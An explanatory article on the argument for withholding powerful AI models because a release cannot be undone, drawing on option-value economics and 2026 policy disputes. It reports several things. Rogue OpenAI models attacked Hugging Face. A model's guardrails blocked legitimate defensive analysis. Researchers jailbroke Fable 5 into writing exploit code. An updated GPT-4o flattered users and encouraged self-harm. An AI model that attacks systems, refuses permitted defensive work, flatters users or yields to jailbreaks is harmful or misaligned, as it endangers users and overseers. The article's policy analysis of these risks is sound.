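# The irreversibility argument against distributing powerful AI tools widely

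## What does the irreversibility argument say, and what does it oppose?

Supporters of the irreversibility argument hold that when nobody can tell in advance whether a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model is dangerous, the safer course is to withhold it until people know more. They reason that a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot get it back, while a developer or government that withholds a harmless one can still release it later. They oppose the view that society does better when capable AI tools reach as many people as possible. The disagreement goes back at least to 2019, when the AI company OpenAI hesitated over publishing a language model called GPT-2, and in July 2026 it became an open dispute among the largest firms in the industry.

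### Dual-use tools and how people get them

Many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help an intruder break in, but it can also help the software's maintainers repair the flaws first. In July 2026 rogue AI models from OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of AI models. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told the broadcaster CNBC that his colleagues first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but its guardrails got in the way because they did not recognise the work as self-defence. The company then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost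 of CNBC's report. Jernite is not a neutral source, since Hugging Face's business depends on distributing open models, but the problem he describes is a general one, because a filter that receives only the text of a request has little to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

The two models in that story differ in who holds the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves and capture what it has learned in training. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer may still keep the training data and much of the code private, which is why Özcan and colleagues think the label "open-source" often overstates how open such a model is. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests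 over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can watch what they do and cut them off.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to run on local machines, weaker monitoring, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model. They trace both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties. For example, a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an outside company, but a criminal can also run one without the developer's knowledge.

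Between a fully public release and a model that nobody outside the laboratory can touch lie many degrees of restriction, a word that covers any rule or choice that keeps a capability from general release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the provider hosts the model or admits only approved users;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders receive the model before the public does;
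- open weights with default safeguards, which a skilled user can strip out but which may still put off a casual one;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

Under the first of these, the provider keeps the power to monitor and withdraw. Under the second, the provider gives up that power permanently once the window closes, and under the last two, from the start.

### Capable tools in many hands

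The proposal under attack favours diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to many users. Its supporters give two reasons, and they are separable.

One argument for wide distribution is that defenders must keep pace with attackers. Commey worries that restricting a model may delay a volunteer who maintains widely used software for longer than it delays an intelligence service. A state agency or organised criminal group that cannot get the model may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release, but the volunteer usually can do none of these things. The number of defenders with access also matters, because independent maintainers look after different programs, in different languages and jurisdictions, that extra copies of a single defensive workflow would not reach.

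The other reason for distributing the tools widely is that it disperses power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that when a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies alone decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for systems on which much of society may come to depend. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), warns of "digital feudalism", an economy in which workers and public agencies rent their tools from a handful of firms. Someone could accept this second reason while doubting the first, for example if they think wide access helps attackers somewhat more than defenders but that dispersing power is worth it.

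Supporters of diffusion often appeal to open-source software, which programmers have shared freely for decades and which now underlies most of the internet. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agree that openness has helped defenders more than attackers in ordinary software, but argue that this does not carry over to highly capable AI models. An attacker can disable such a model's safeguards and can add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data). Researchers need more time and money to find flaws in these models than in ordinary software, and the fixes are seldom simple. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the flawed one.

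### The argument in four premises

OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API. Because it could not easily predict how people would use the model, it thought it "inherently safer" to start with hosted access and widen it over time than to publish a model whose availability it could not later adjust. Seger and colleagues come closest to stating the argument in full. They write that open release has no "undo" function and that some future models will be too risky to open "at least initially", though they may become safe to open later.

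1. Nobody can recall a released capability. A developer can stop further downloads but cannot reach the copies that people already have. The question that tests this premise is what exactly escapes at release, since the weights, the safeguards and the knowledge of how to build such a model may not all behave alike.
2. Whoever imposes a restriction can relax it. Two questions test this: whether governments and companies ever do undo restrictions and their means of enforcement, and whether relaxing a restriction restores what it cost in the meantime.
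3. It is uncertain whether release does net harm. Here the answer depends on whom withholding delays, and on whether restricted access concentrates offensive capability among those who have it.
4. Waiting will tell decision-makers more. The general question behind this premise is why it can be right to wait before an act that nobody can undo; economists call the extra worth of such waiting quasi-option value.

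The conclusion is that access to powerful AI tools should be restricted for now. Someone who accepts all four premises may still ask whether some other release policy would keep more choices open than either a ban or a full release.

The release of GPT-2 followed this pattern on a small scale. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, recalls that it first published only a small version of the model, watched for misuse at each stage, saw no significant effects, and then released the full weights. This gives some support to premises 2 and 4. However, GPT-2 is only one model, and a weak one by present standards. OpenAI had also imposed the restriction itself, so relaxing it did not require repealing a law or disbanding an agency.

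The four premises do not include the claim that release is probably harmful, so a person who expects a given release to do good on balance can still accept the conclusion if the possible harm is very large, little is lost by delaying, and the wait is likely to produce useful information. The argument depends heavily on premise 4. If the decision-maker learned nothing by waiting, they would face the same gamble a year later and would have lost a year of benefits. The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that restriction works. A developer who holds back a model while a rival publishes an equivalent one bears the losses from delay and prevents little harm.

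Seger and colleagues have a further reason for waiting that premise 4 does not capture. They expect models to become safer to open as society grows more resilient and safety techniques improve, which could justify delay even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. The reason in premise 4 requires somebody to run tests and study the results during the delay, while this one requires somebody to repair software or strengthen public health. If nobody does either, these reasons give little support for a restriction.

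Opponents often share the third premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven routes to misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. Their survey dates from February 2024 and concerns far weaker models than those of 2026, but its point about method still stands. Brooks argues from the same kind of uncertainty that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that reaches a minimum level of confidence. He concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model if its dangers come to light only after release. A defender of the irreversibility argument would consider that concession central, because the confident evidence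 may then arrive when nobody can act on it. Brooks would answer that general-purpose technologies always come with unproven risks, and that restricting all of them on that basis would have blocked many useful ones.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument became urgent in practice with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. It came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and the Trump administration considered measures against such models. A group of companies responded with an open letter on 24 July 2026. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined within days. By 3 August the letter had more than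 270 signatories, according to the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page.

The signatories make both parts of the case for diffusion. They argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They concede most of premise 1, acknowledging that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they reject the conclusion that release should therefore be prohibited. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections against "real and demonstrated harms". That preference suits cases where harm from weaker models gives warning of harm from stronger ones, but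 it is poorly suited to a capability whose first serious damage is on a large scale.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign, but replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that open-weight models potentially present a higher risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence against a pandemic takes years even in the best case, as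 the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed showed.

Amodei presents the example as a worry about future models, but it shows that the balance between attack and defence may differ from field to field. Maintainers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days of learning of it, but no one can vaccinate a population that fast. A general claim that openness favours either defenders or attackers therefore needs support in each field separately.

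Amodei nevertheless rejected a ban, arguing that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop malicious users, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, or keep an authoritarian state from secretly training a model for its own army. He considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to replace the two camps' assumptions with evidence. He did not address the signatories' point about single points of failure in his reply of 27 July, though he spoke about concentration in August.

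Both sides have money at stake. PPC Land reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small builders, and that Amodei's preferred remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power. These motives are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't affect whether the four premises are true.

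### Who defends the argument in its pure form?

In its pure form, the argument implies that developers should withhold every capability whose net effect is uncertain, which at release means nearly every new one. Few people defend that position. Seger and colleagues limit their advice to some highly capable models and say open-sourcing had brought large net benefits up to the time of writing. OpenAI told the same agency in 2024 that it regarded both open weights and hosted products as tools for beneficial AI. Özcan and colleagues, who warn that open models come with "no undo button", reject the choice between open and closed and propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows full open release where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after hostile modification. It postpones release only when a model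 crosses set red lines, pending a new evaluation. The closest proposals to the pure form may be the bipartisan ones in the US Congress that Brooks describes, under which developers could license only low-risk frontier models for open-source use.

With a threshold of this kind, the argument applies only where the possible harm is already grave, so its defenders need to say how grave and how likely that harm is. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attempts this for models that could give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. It offers a personal guess that releasing such models openly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. The essay also suggests that open weights speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI, and that these effects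 on the risks from later, far more powerful systems could easily outweigh the other effects of release.

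## Why can it be right to wait before an act that cannot be undone?

Postponing a release can be the better choice even when the release would do more good than harm on average. Economists established the general point in 1974, in work on land and investment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied irreversible acts whose consequences become clearer with time. They found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected costs and benefits of going ahead, leads people to approve such acts too readily. Michael Hanemann later restated their result in simpler notation and explained the source of the value that this analysis leaves out.

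Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe a planner who can develop a tract of wild land in either of two periods. Development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but will learn the second-period benefits only from research completed before that period begins. Preserving the land in the first period lets the planner use the research to decide whether to develop it in the second, a choice that developing at once would rule out.

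Without research, the planner has to choose a single policy for the second period, the one with the best average result. With research, the planner can choose the best policy for whatever turns out to be true. By Jensen's inequality, the average of those best results is never lower than the best average result of a single policy. The prospect of learning can therefore raise the value of preserving the land, but it doesn't change the value of developing at once, because that leaves the planner nothing to decide later.

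Fisher and Hanemann illustrated this with the partly hypothetical case of a wild relative of maize from the Mexican state of Jalisco that might lead to a perennial crop. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation, but keeping the choice open was still worth $328 million. On these figures, the planner should develop at once only if the first-period benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

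### A release in numbers

Suppose a developer has a tool with a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Releasing it now brings an immediate benefit of 5, followed by a further benefit of 30 if the tool is benign or a loss of 100 if it is harmful. If the developer waits, it gives up the immediate benefit but can still release the tool later. These figures are invented for illustration.

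| Choice | Tool is benign (0.8) | Tool is harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 + 30 = 35 | 5 − 100 = −95 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 30 | −100 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 30 | 0 | 24 |

The expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A developer who compares releasing now with never releasing will release, since releasing has an expected value of 9 and never releasing has a value of 0. A developer who considers waiting but expects to learn nothing will also release, since the delay loses 5 and leaves the same gamble. But if the developer will learn during the delay whether the tool is harmful, waiting is worth 24, because the developer can then release a benign tool and shelve a harmful one.

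The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, here 24 − 4 = 20. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it as a notional tax on the irreversible act. Someone who ignores future information can still reach the right decision by subtracting 20 from the value of releasing now, which leaves −11, less than the 4 for waiting.

Learning is seldom certain, so let q be the probability that the truth emerges before the developer has to decide again. Waiting is then worth 24 with probability q and 4 otherwise, or 4 + 20q on average. This is more than 9, the value of release, when q is above 0.25, and release is better when q is below 0.25. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely decision-makers are to learn more. With these numbers, a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth would not justify the delay.

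The benefit of 30 does not affect that threshold, because a developer obtains it if the tool is benign, whether they release now or wait. Waiting is better when the 5 it loses is smaller than the expected harm that learning would prevent, which is 20q. Someone who thinks the tool's later benefits are 300 rather than 30 should still wait whenever q is above 0.25. Expecting large benefits from a tool is therefore a weaker reply to the irreversibility argument than it first appears. It becomes a strong reply if delay destroys part of the later benefits, which the example assumes it does not.

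Test results can also be wrong. If a test never flags a benign tool as harmful but catches only half of the harmful ones, waiting is worth 14, the same as when q is 0.5, because the test prevents half of the expected harm. If the test also flags a fifth of benign tools, and the developer shelves them, waiting is worth only 9.2, hardly better than releasing now. People who want developers to wait for test results therefore need tests with few false alarms as well as few misses.

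Waiting looks good in this example partly because we also assume that no rival supplies the same tool during the delay and that the developer releases the tool once the news is good.

### Two kinds of option value

Economists who study business investment have a similar idea, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare a firm's chance to build a factory later with a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the value of this kind of option is equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on a later correction by Mensink and Requate to show that the two values differ.

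The quasi-option value is how much learning adds once the developer has decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is how much the chance to wait and learn adds to the value of the best now-or-never choice. In the example, the best now-or-never choice is to release, which is worth 9. The chance to wait and learn raises the value to 24, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 24 − 9 = 15.

Traeger also defines a simple option value, which is the value of being able to release later if the developer learns nothing by waiting. In this example it is 4. Releasing now is right only if its expected value is greater than the quasi-option value plus the simple option value. The expected value of releasing now is 9, which is less than 20 + 4, so the developer should wait.

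Mixing up these quantities can lead to the wrong decision. If q is 0.3, the quasi-option value falls to 6. A developer who compared only this with the 9 from releasing now would release, but waiting is worth 10, because it also includes the simple option value of 4. If q is 0.2, the quasi-option value is 4 and waiting is worth 8, so the developer should release even though learning still has some value. In that case the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist A. Myrick Freeman made this sort of mistake in 1984, when he treated the net benefit of preservation as the quasi-option value, even though only the net benefit can be negative.

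The difference also matters for research budgets. A developer should pay at most 15 for research that is certain to reveal the truth, because it could have had 9 without any research. Nor should anyone add 20 to the 24 as a bonus for caution, since the 24 already includes it. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman on this point, and treat the quasi-option value as a result of a properly constructed analysis rather than a separate benefit to add to it.

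In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected net value is 1. The decision-maker can learn which it will be by waiting one period, but later gains count for less. Waiting is right only if a gain one period later is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today. A less patient decision-maker should go ahead at once, even though the project is irreversible and waiting would reveal the payoff.

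Arrow and Fisher allowed for such cases from the start. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

### Risk aversion and the size of the harm

The developer in the example is risk-neutral, so it regards a certain 9 and a gamble worth 9 on average as equally good. It waits because information will change what it does. A risk-averse developer, who would give up some expected value to avoid a gamble, has another reason to avoid the possible −95, but that reason applies to reversible gambles too. Fisher explains that Arrow and Fisher chose the name "quasi-option value" to distinguish their idea from an older concept of option value, which depended on risk aversion and could be positive or negative.

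The result also holds for harms far smaller than a catastrophe. If every figure in the example were divided by a thousand, the threshold for q would still be 0.25. But the size of the harm relative to the other figures matters. With a harm of 50 instead of 100, q would have to exceed 0.5 to justify waiting, and with a harm of 25 or less, no research could justify waiting. With a harm above 145, releasing now has a negative expected value, and the developer should refuse to release even if it expects to learn nothing.

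That last case is a different argument for restriction, though people often present the two together. The LessWrong essay's guess at the yearly deaths from openly releasing certain models is a claim about the size of the harm. If the guess were right and nothing else outweighed those deaths, the models should stay closed whether or not anyone expected to learn more. Quasi-option value matters in less obvious cases, where release looks worthwhile on present evidence.

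### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has turned these two arguments into separate principles for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he calls the first the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. Sunstein restates the principle in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), where he describes this loss as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. In the example above, the premium is the 5 that the developer gives up.

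Sunstein's second principle, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst case. Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may put off precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And regulators may face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

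The third ground is a serious problem for the numerical example, which assumes a probability of 0.2 that the tool is harmful. For a new kind of AI model, nobody may be able to defend that figure over 0.02 or 0.5. At 0.02, the threshold for q would be 2.5, which no probability can reach, while at 0.5 the developer should refuse to release the tool even without learning anything more. A regulator who cannot settle the probability may decide to give extra weight to the worst outcome, but Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

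Some existing law reflects a concern with irreversibility. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action, and courts have required them to do so before making the commitments. The Act does not, however, forbid such commitments.

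*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts two attitudes to uncertainty, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". In climate policy, acting means cutting emissions before the evidence is complete. The corresponding precaution with an AI model is to withhold it until more is known, so this counts as "act, then learn" even though it involves waiting. The companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 in effect asked governments to "wait and learn" about regulation. The theorem supports whichever delay avoids the irreversible step, which is simple to apply if only one side of the choice is irreversible.

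Often both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. The loss of 5 in the example is of this kind. Pindyck likewise distinguishes irreversible environmental damage from the irrecoverable money spent to prevent it. Sunstein concludes that regulators should apply the principle knowing that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

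He also describes a second meaning of irreversibility, which comes from environmental ethics. When a species becomes extinct, many people feel they have lost something different in kind from money, even if they would not call its value infinite. On this view, entering −100 in the table is a problem because a single scale may not fit both the benefits and the harm. This meaning gives no rule for when to wait. It might apply to deaths in an epidemic that an AI tool helped to cause, but much less naturally to losses from fraud.

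### When better information favours acting sooner

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices, and Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that they can prove it for that case but not in general. The general case matters for AI because access is often a matter of degree. For example, the provider of a hosted model can decide how many people to admit each month, and the harm may build up with total use.

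Larry Epstein gave a general test in *Decision-Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) adapts it to harms that accumulate. The test considers how much doing slightly more today would affect future welfare, and how this effect varies with beliefs about the danger. The prospect of better information spreads the possible later beliefs further apart, towards certainty one way or the other, without changing their average. If the curve relating the effect to beliefs is concave (bends downwards), this spreading lowers the average effect, and people should do less today. If the curve is convex, they should do more, and if it is neither, the answer depends on the details.

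The test often gives no clear answer when an act today both limits later choices and directly affects future welfare. Gollier and colleagues cite Alistair and David Ulph, who found in a simple model of global warming that the prospect of learning more could justify higher emissions now.

Gollier and colleagues model a useful product that may prove toxic. Part of what people consume in the first period remains in the second, like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the damage is proportional to the accumulated amount. The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on consumption today. People expect to manage the danger more efficiently and so to be better off, which makes them worry less and consume more. But their future exposure will depend on what scientists discover, which makes the future more variable from today's point of view and leads a prudent society to consume less.

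Which effect is stronger depends on two properties of the utility function v, which gives a person's satisfaction from each amount of consumption x. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises, and so how much a person dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes a person save. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reduces consumption today if and only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, or P ≥ 2A.

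This is a demanding condition. In a widely used family of utility functions, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where the constant γ is relative risk aversion. The condition then reduces to γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Within this family, strong risk aversion undermines the case for early caution, contrary to what most people would expect.

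Their simulations isolate the effect of irreversibility. With γ at 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when people could remove the accumulated substance later, and from 10 to less than 2 when they could not. With γ at 2, better information sometimes reduced consumption and sometimes increased it, even when the build-up was irreversible. Irreversibility always favoured caution, but the other effects could be stronger.

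The irreversibility argument can still hold when prudence is less than twice risk aversion. The single release in the example is an all-or-nothing choice, so the prospect of learning can only raise the value of waiting, whatever the developer's attitude to risk, provided that the figures measure utility. The condition on prudence is a problem for anyone extending the argument from one decision about publishing a model's weights to a policy on how much access to allow over time.

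### What if people learn mainly from the release itself?

In the planner's problem, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that sometimes the act itself produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and concede that the 1974 conclusions do not apply to it. If people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development is stronger.

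For Fisher and Hanemann, the first question is whether development is the only source of the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is oil in commercial quantities, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without destroying the plants' habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions resembled the plant example, because the main uncertainty was about what would be lost, and research could investigate that without development.

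AI tools seem to involve both sorts of uncertainty. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can discover a particular kind of software flaw. They can't as easily find out how many criminals will use it, how quickly maintainers will repair the flaws, or what new uses people will think of. Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing before release relies on independent learning, and is likely to work better for questions about a model's abilities than about its effects on society.

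If only a full release could reveal those effects, q would be zero for as long as the developer waited. Release would then be worth 9 and waiting 4, so the argument from quasi-option value would fail. However, if the tool turned out to be harmful, people would already have copies, and the information would come too late for the developer to avoid the loss of 100. Release would still be worth only 9, and what people learned from it would help only with later decisions, such as whether to publish the next model. Supporters of diffusion who say that society learns by using a technology have a stronger case when society can still change course afterwards.

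Much therefore depends on Fisher and Hanemann's other empirical question, how much development it takes to obtain the information. Freeman had assumed that any amount would reveal everything. If so, a very small trial would be enough, and the developer would have no reason to do the rest before seeing the result. An AI developer might run such a trial through hosted access or a staged release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Hugging Face's trouble with Fable 5's guardrails likewise became known without Anthropic publishing the model's weights.

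A small trial may provide good information about a model's benefits and ordinary accidents but poor information about deliberate misuse, which is the harm the irreversibility argument is mostly about. Criminals have good reason to avoid a service that monitors them, and a hosted trial cannot show what people would do with a model after removing its safeguards. A low rate of misuse during the trial may therefore be weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe.

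Whether learning is dependent also varies with who is deciding. A single developer can hold back its own model and watch what happens when a rival releases one, which gives it an independent source of information. A government that restricts every developer loses that source, at least within its own borders. To keep q above 0.25, it would have to rely on laboratory tests, limited trials or the experience of other countries.

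## What exactly cannot be taken back after a release?

The first premise of the irreversibility argument is that nobody can recall a released capability. How far this is true depends on the form of release and on what people want to get back. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense. In one of his examples, a man plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back, but nobody takes special precautions against losses like that. So the premise supports restriction only if release removes a choice that people may badly want later.

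Releasing a model may have four permanent effects. Copies may stay in circulation. The developer may lose the ability to monitor how people use the model. Safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, may stop working. Somebody may also use the model to do irreparable harm.

| What may be permanent | Published weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Remain wherever anyone has saved them | Stay with the provider, barring theft |
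| Loss of monitoring | Begins with the first download | Does not occur while the provider runs the service |
| Loss of safeguards | Users can remove them, and the developer cannot restore them | The provider can repair them for all users at once |
| Harm | Past harm remains, and more can follow | Past harm remains, but the provider can cut off further use |

A copy of a model does no harm until someone runs it, but its owner can run it unobserved and without safeguards, even after the developer has learned that the model is dangerous. Copies, lost monitoring and lost safeguards therefore limit how much further harm people can prevent once they discover the danger. No form of release lets anyone undo the harm that has already happened.

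Sunstein describes a financial option that fits this difference well: the right to abandon a project at a fixed price if some specified bad event occurs. The provider of a hosted model has a similar right, though using it disrupts users. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that right. Sunstein also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, writing that without early precautions the results of climate change may be irreversible, "or at best difficult and expensive to reverse". Much of the disagreement about open weights is over how difficult and expensive it would be to reverse a release.

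The ability to withdraw a model can be worth a lot. In the numerical example, a harmful tool causes a loss of 100. Suppose the harm builds up gradually, and the provider of a hosted model notices it and withdraws the model after a quarter of the harm has occurred. The loss is then 25, and releasing now is worth 5 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 25 = 24, the same as waiting was worth when the developer was certain to learn the truth. Publishing the weights is worth only 9, because the developer can't stop the remaining harm. The comparison assumes that the provider notices the harm in time and that hosted access brings the same benefits as open weights, which supporters of open models would dispute.

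### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted partners could use for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, 2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

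The government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

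Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this result. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, and that she also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

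The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. By then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

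A provider can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, repair its safeguards and put it back, but nobody can recall a capability that many models share. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension did not remove the ability that had worried officials, because anyone could get the same results from other models.

The suspension also could not retrieve anything that users had obtained in the three days before it. Anthropic did have records to examine, because it had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Safeguards on hosted models can therefore fail too, but the provider can see that they have failed and change them.

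Someone still has to judge when a failure is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for this, and it has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort those attacks require, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion, which measures marginal risk. Without such a standard, officials may withdraw a model over a trivial finding or leave a dangerous model in service.

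### Copying a hosted model through its answers

Others can copy a hosted model's capabilities even if its weights never leave the provider's computers. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to make a smaller model emulate the behaviour and performance of a larger one. A rival sends the hosted model many questions and trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. If the provider later withdraws the original, the rival's model still works, and the provider cannot monitor it or add safeguards to it.

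Distillation makes hosted access less reversible than it appears in the table, but a distilled model is a poorer copy than a downloaded one. Distillation can use only the answers that the provider's safeguards let through. If a classifier blocks detailed answers about dangerous viruses, the copy will learn little about them from that source, though it may still pick up general programming or reasoning skills that its owner can use for harm. Solaiman and colleagues note that providers can also limit the rate of requests and block users at any time. These obstacles slow down distillation, but someone who downloads published weights faces none of them and gets an exact copy.

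### Safeguards on published weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights, and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

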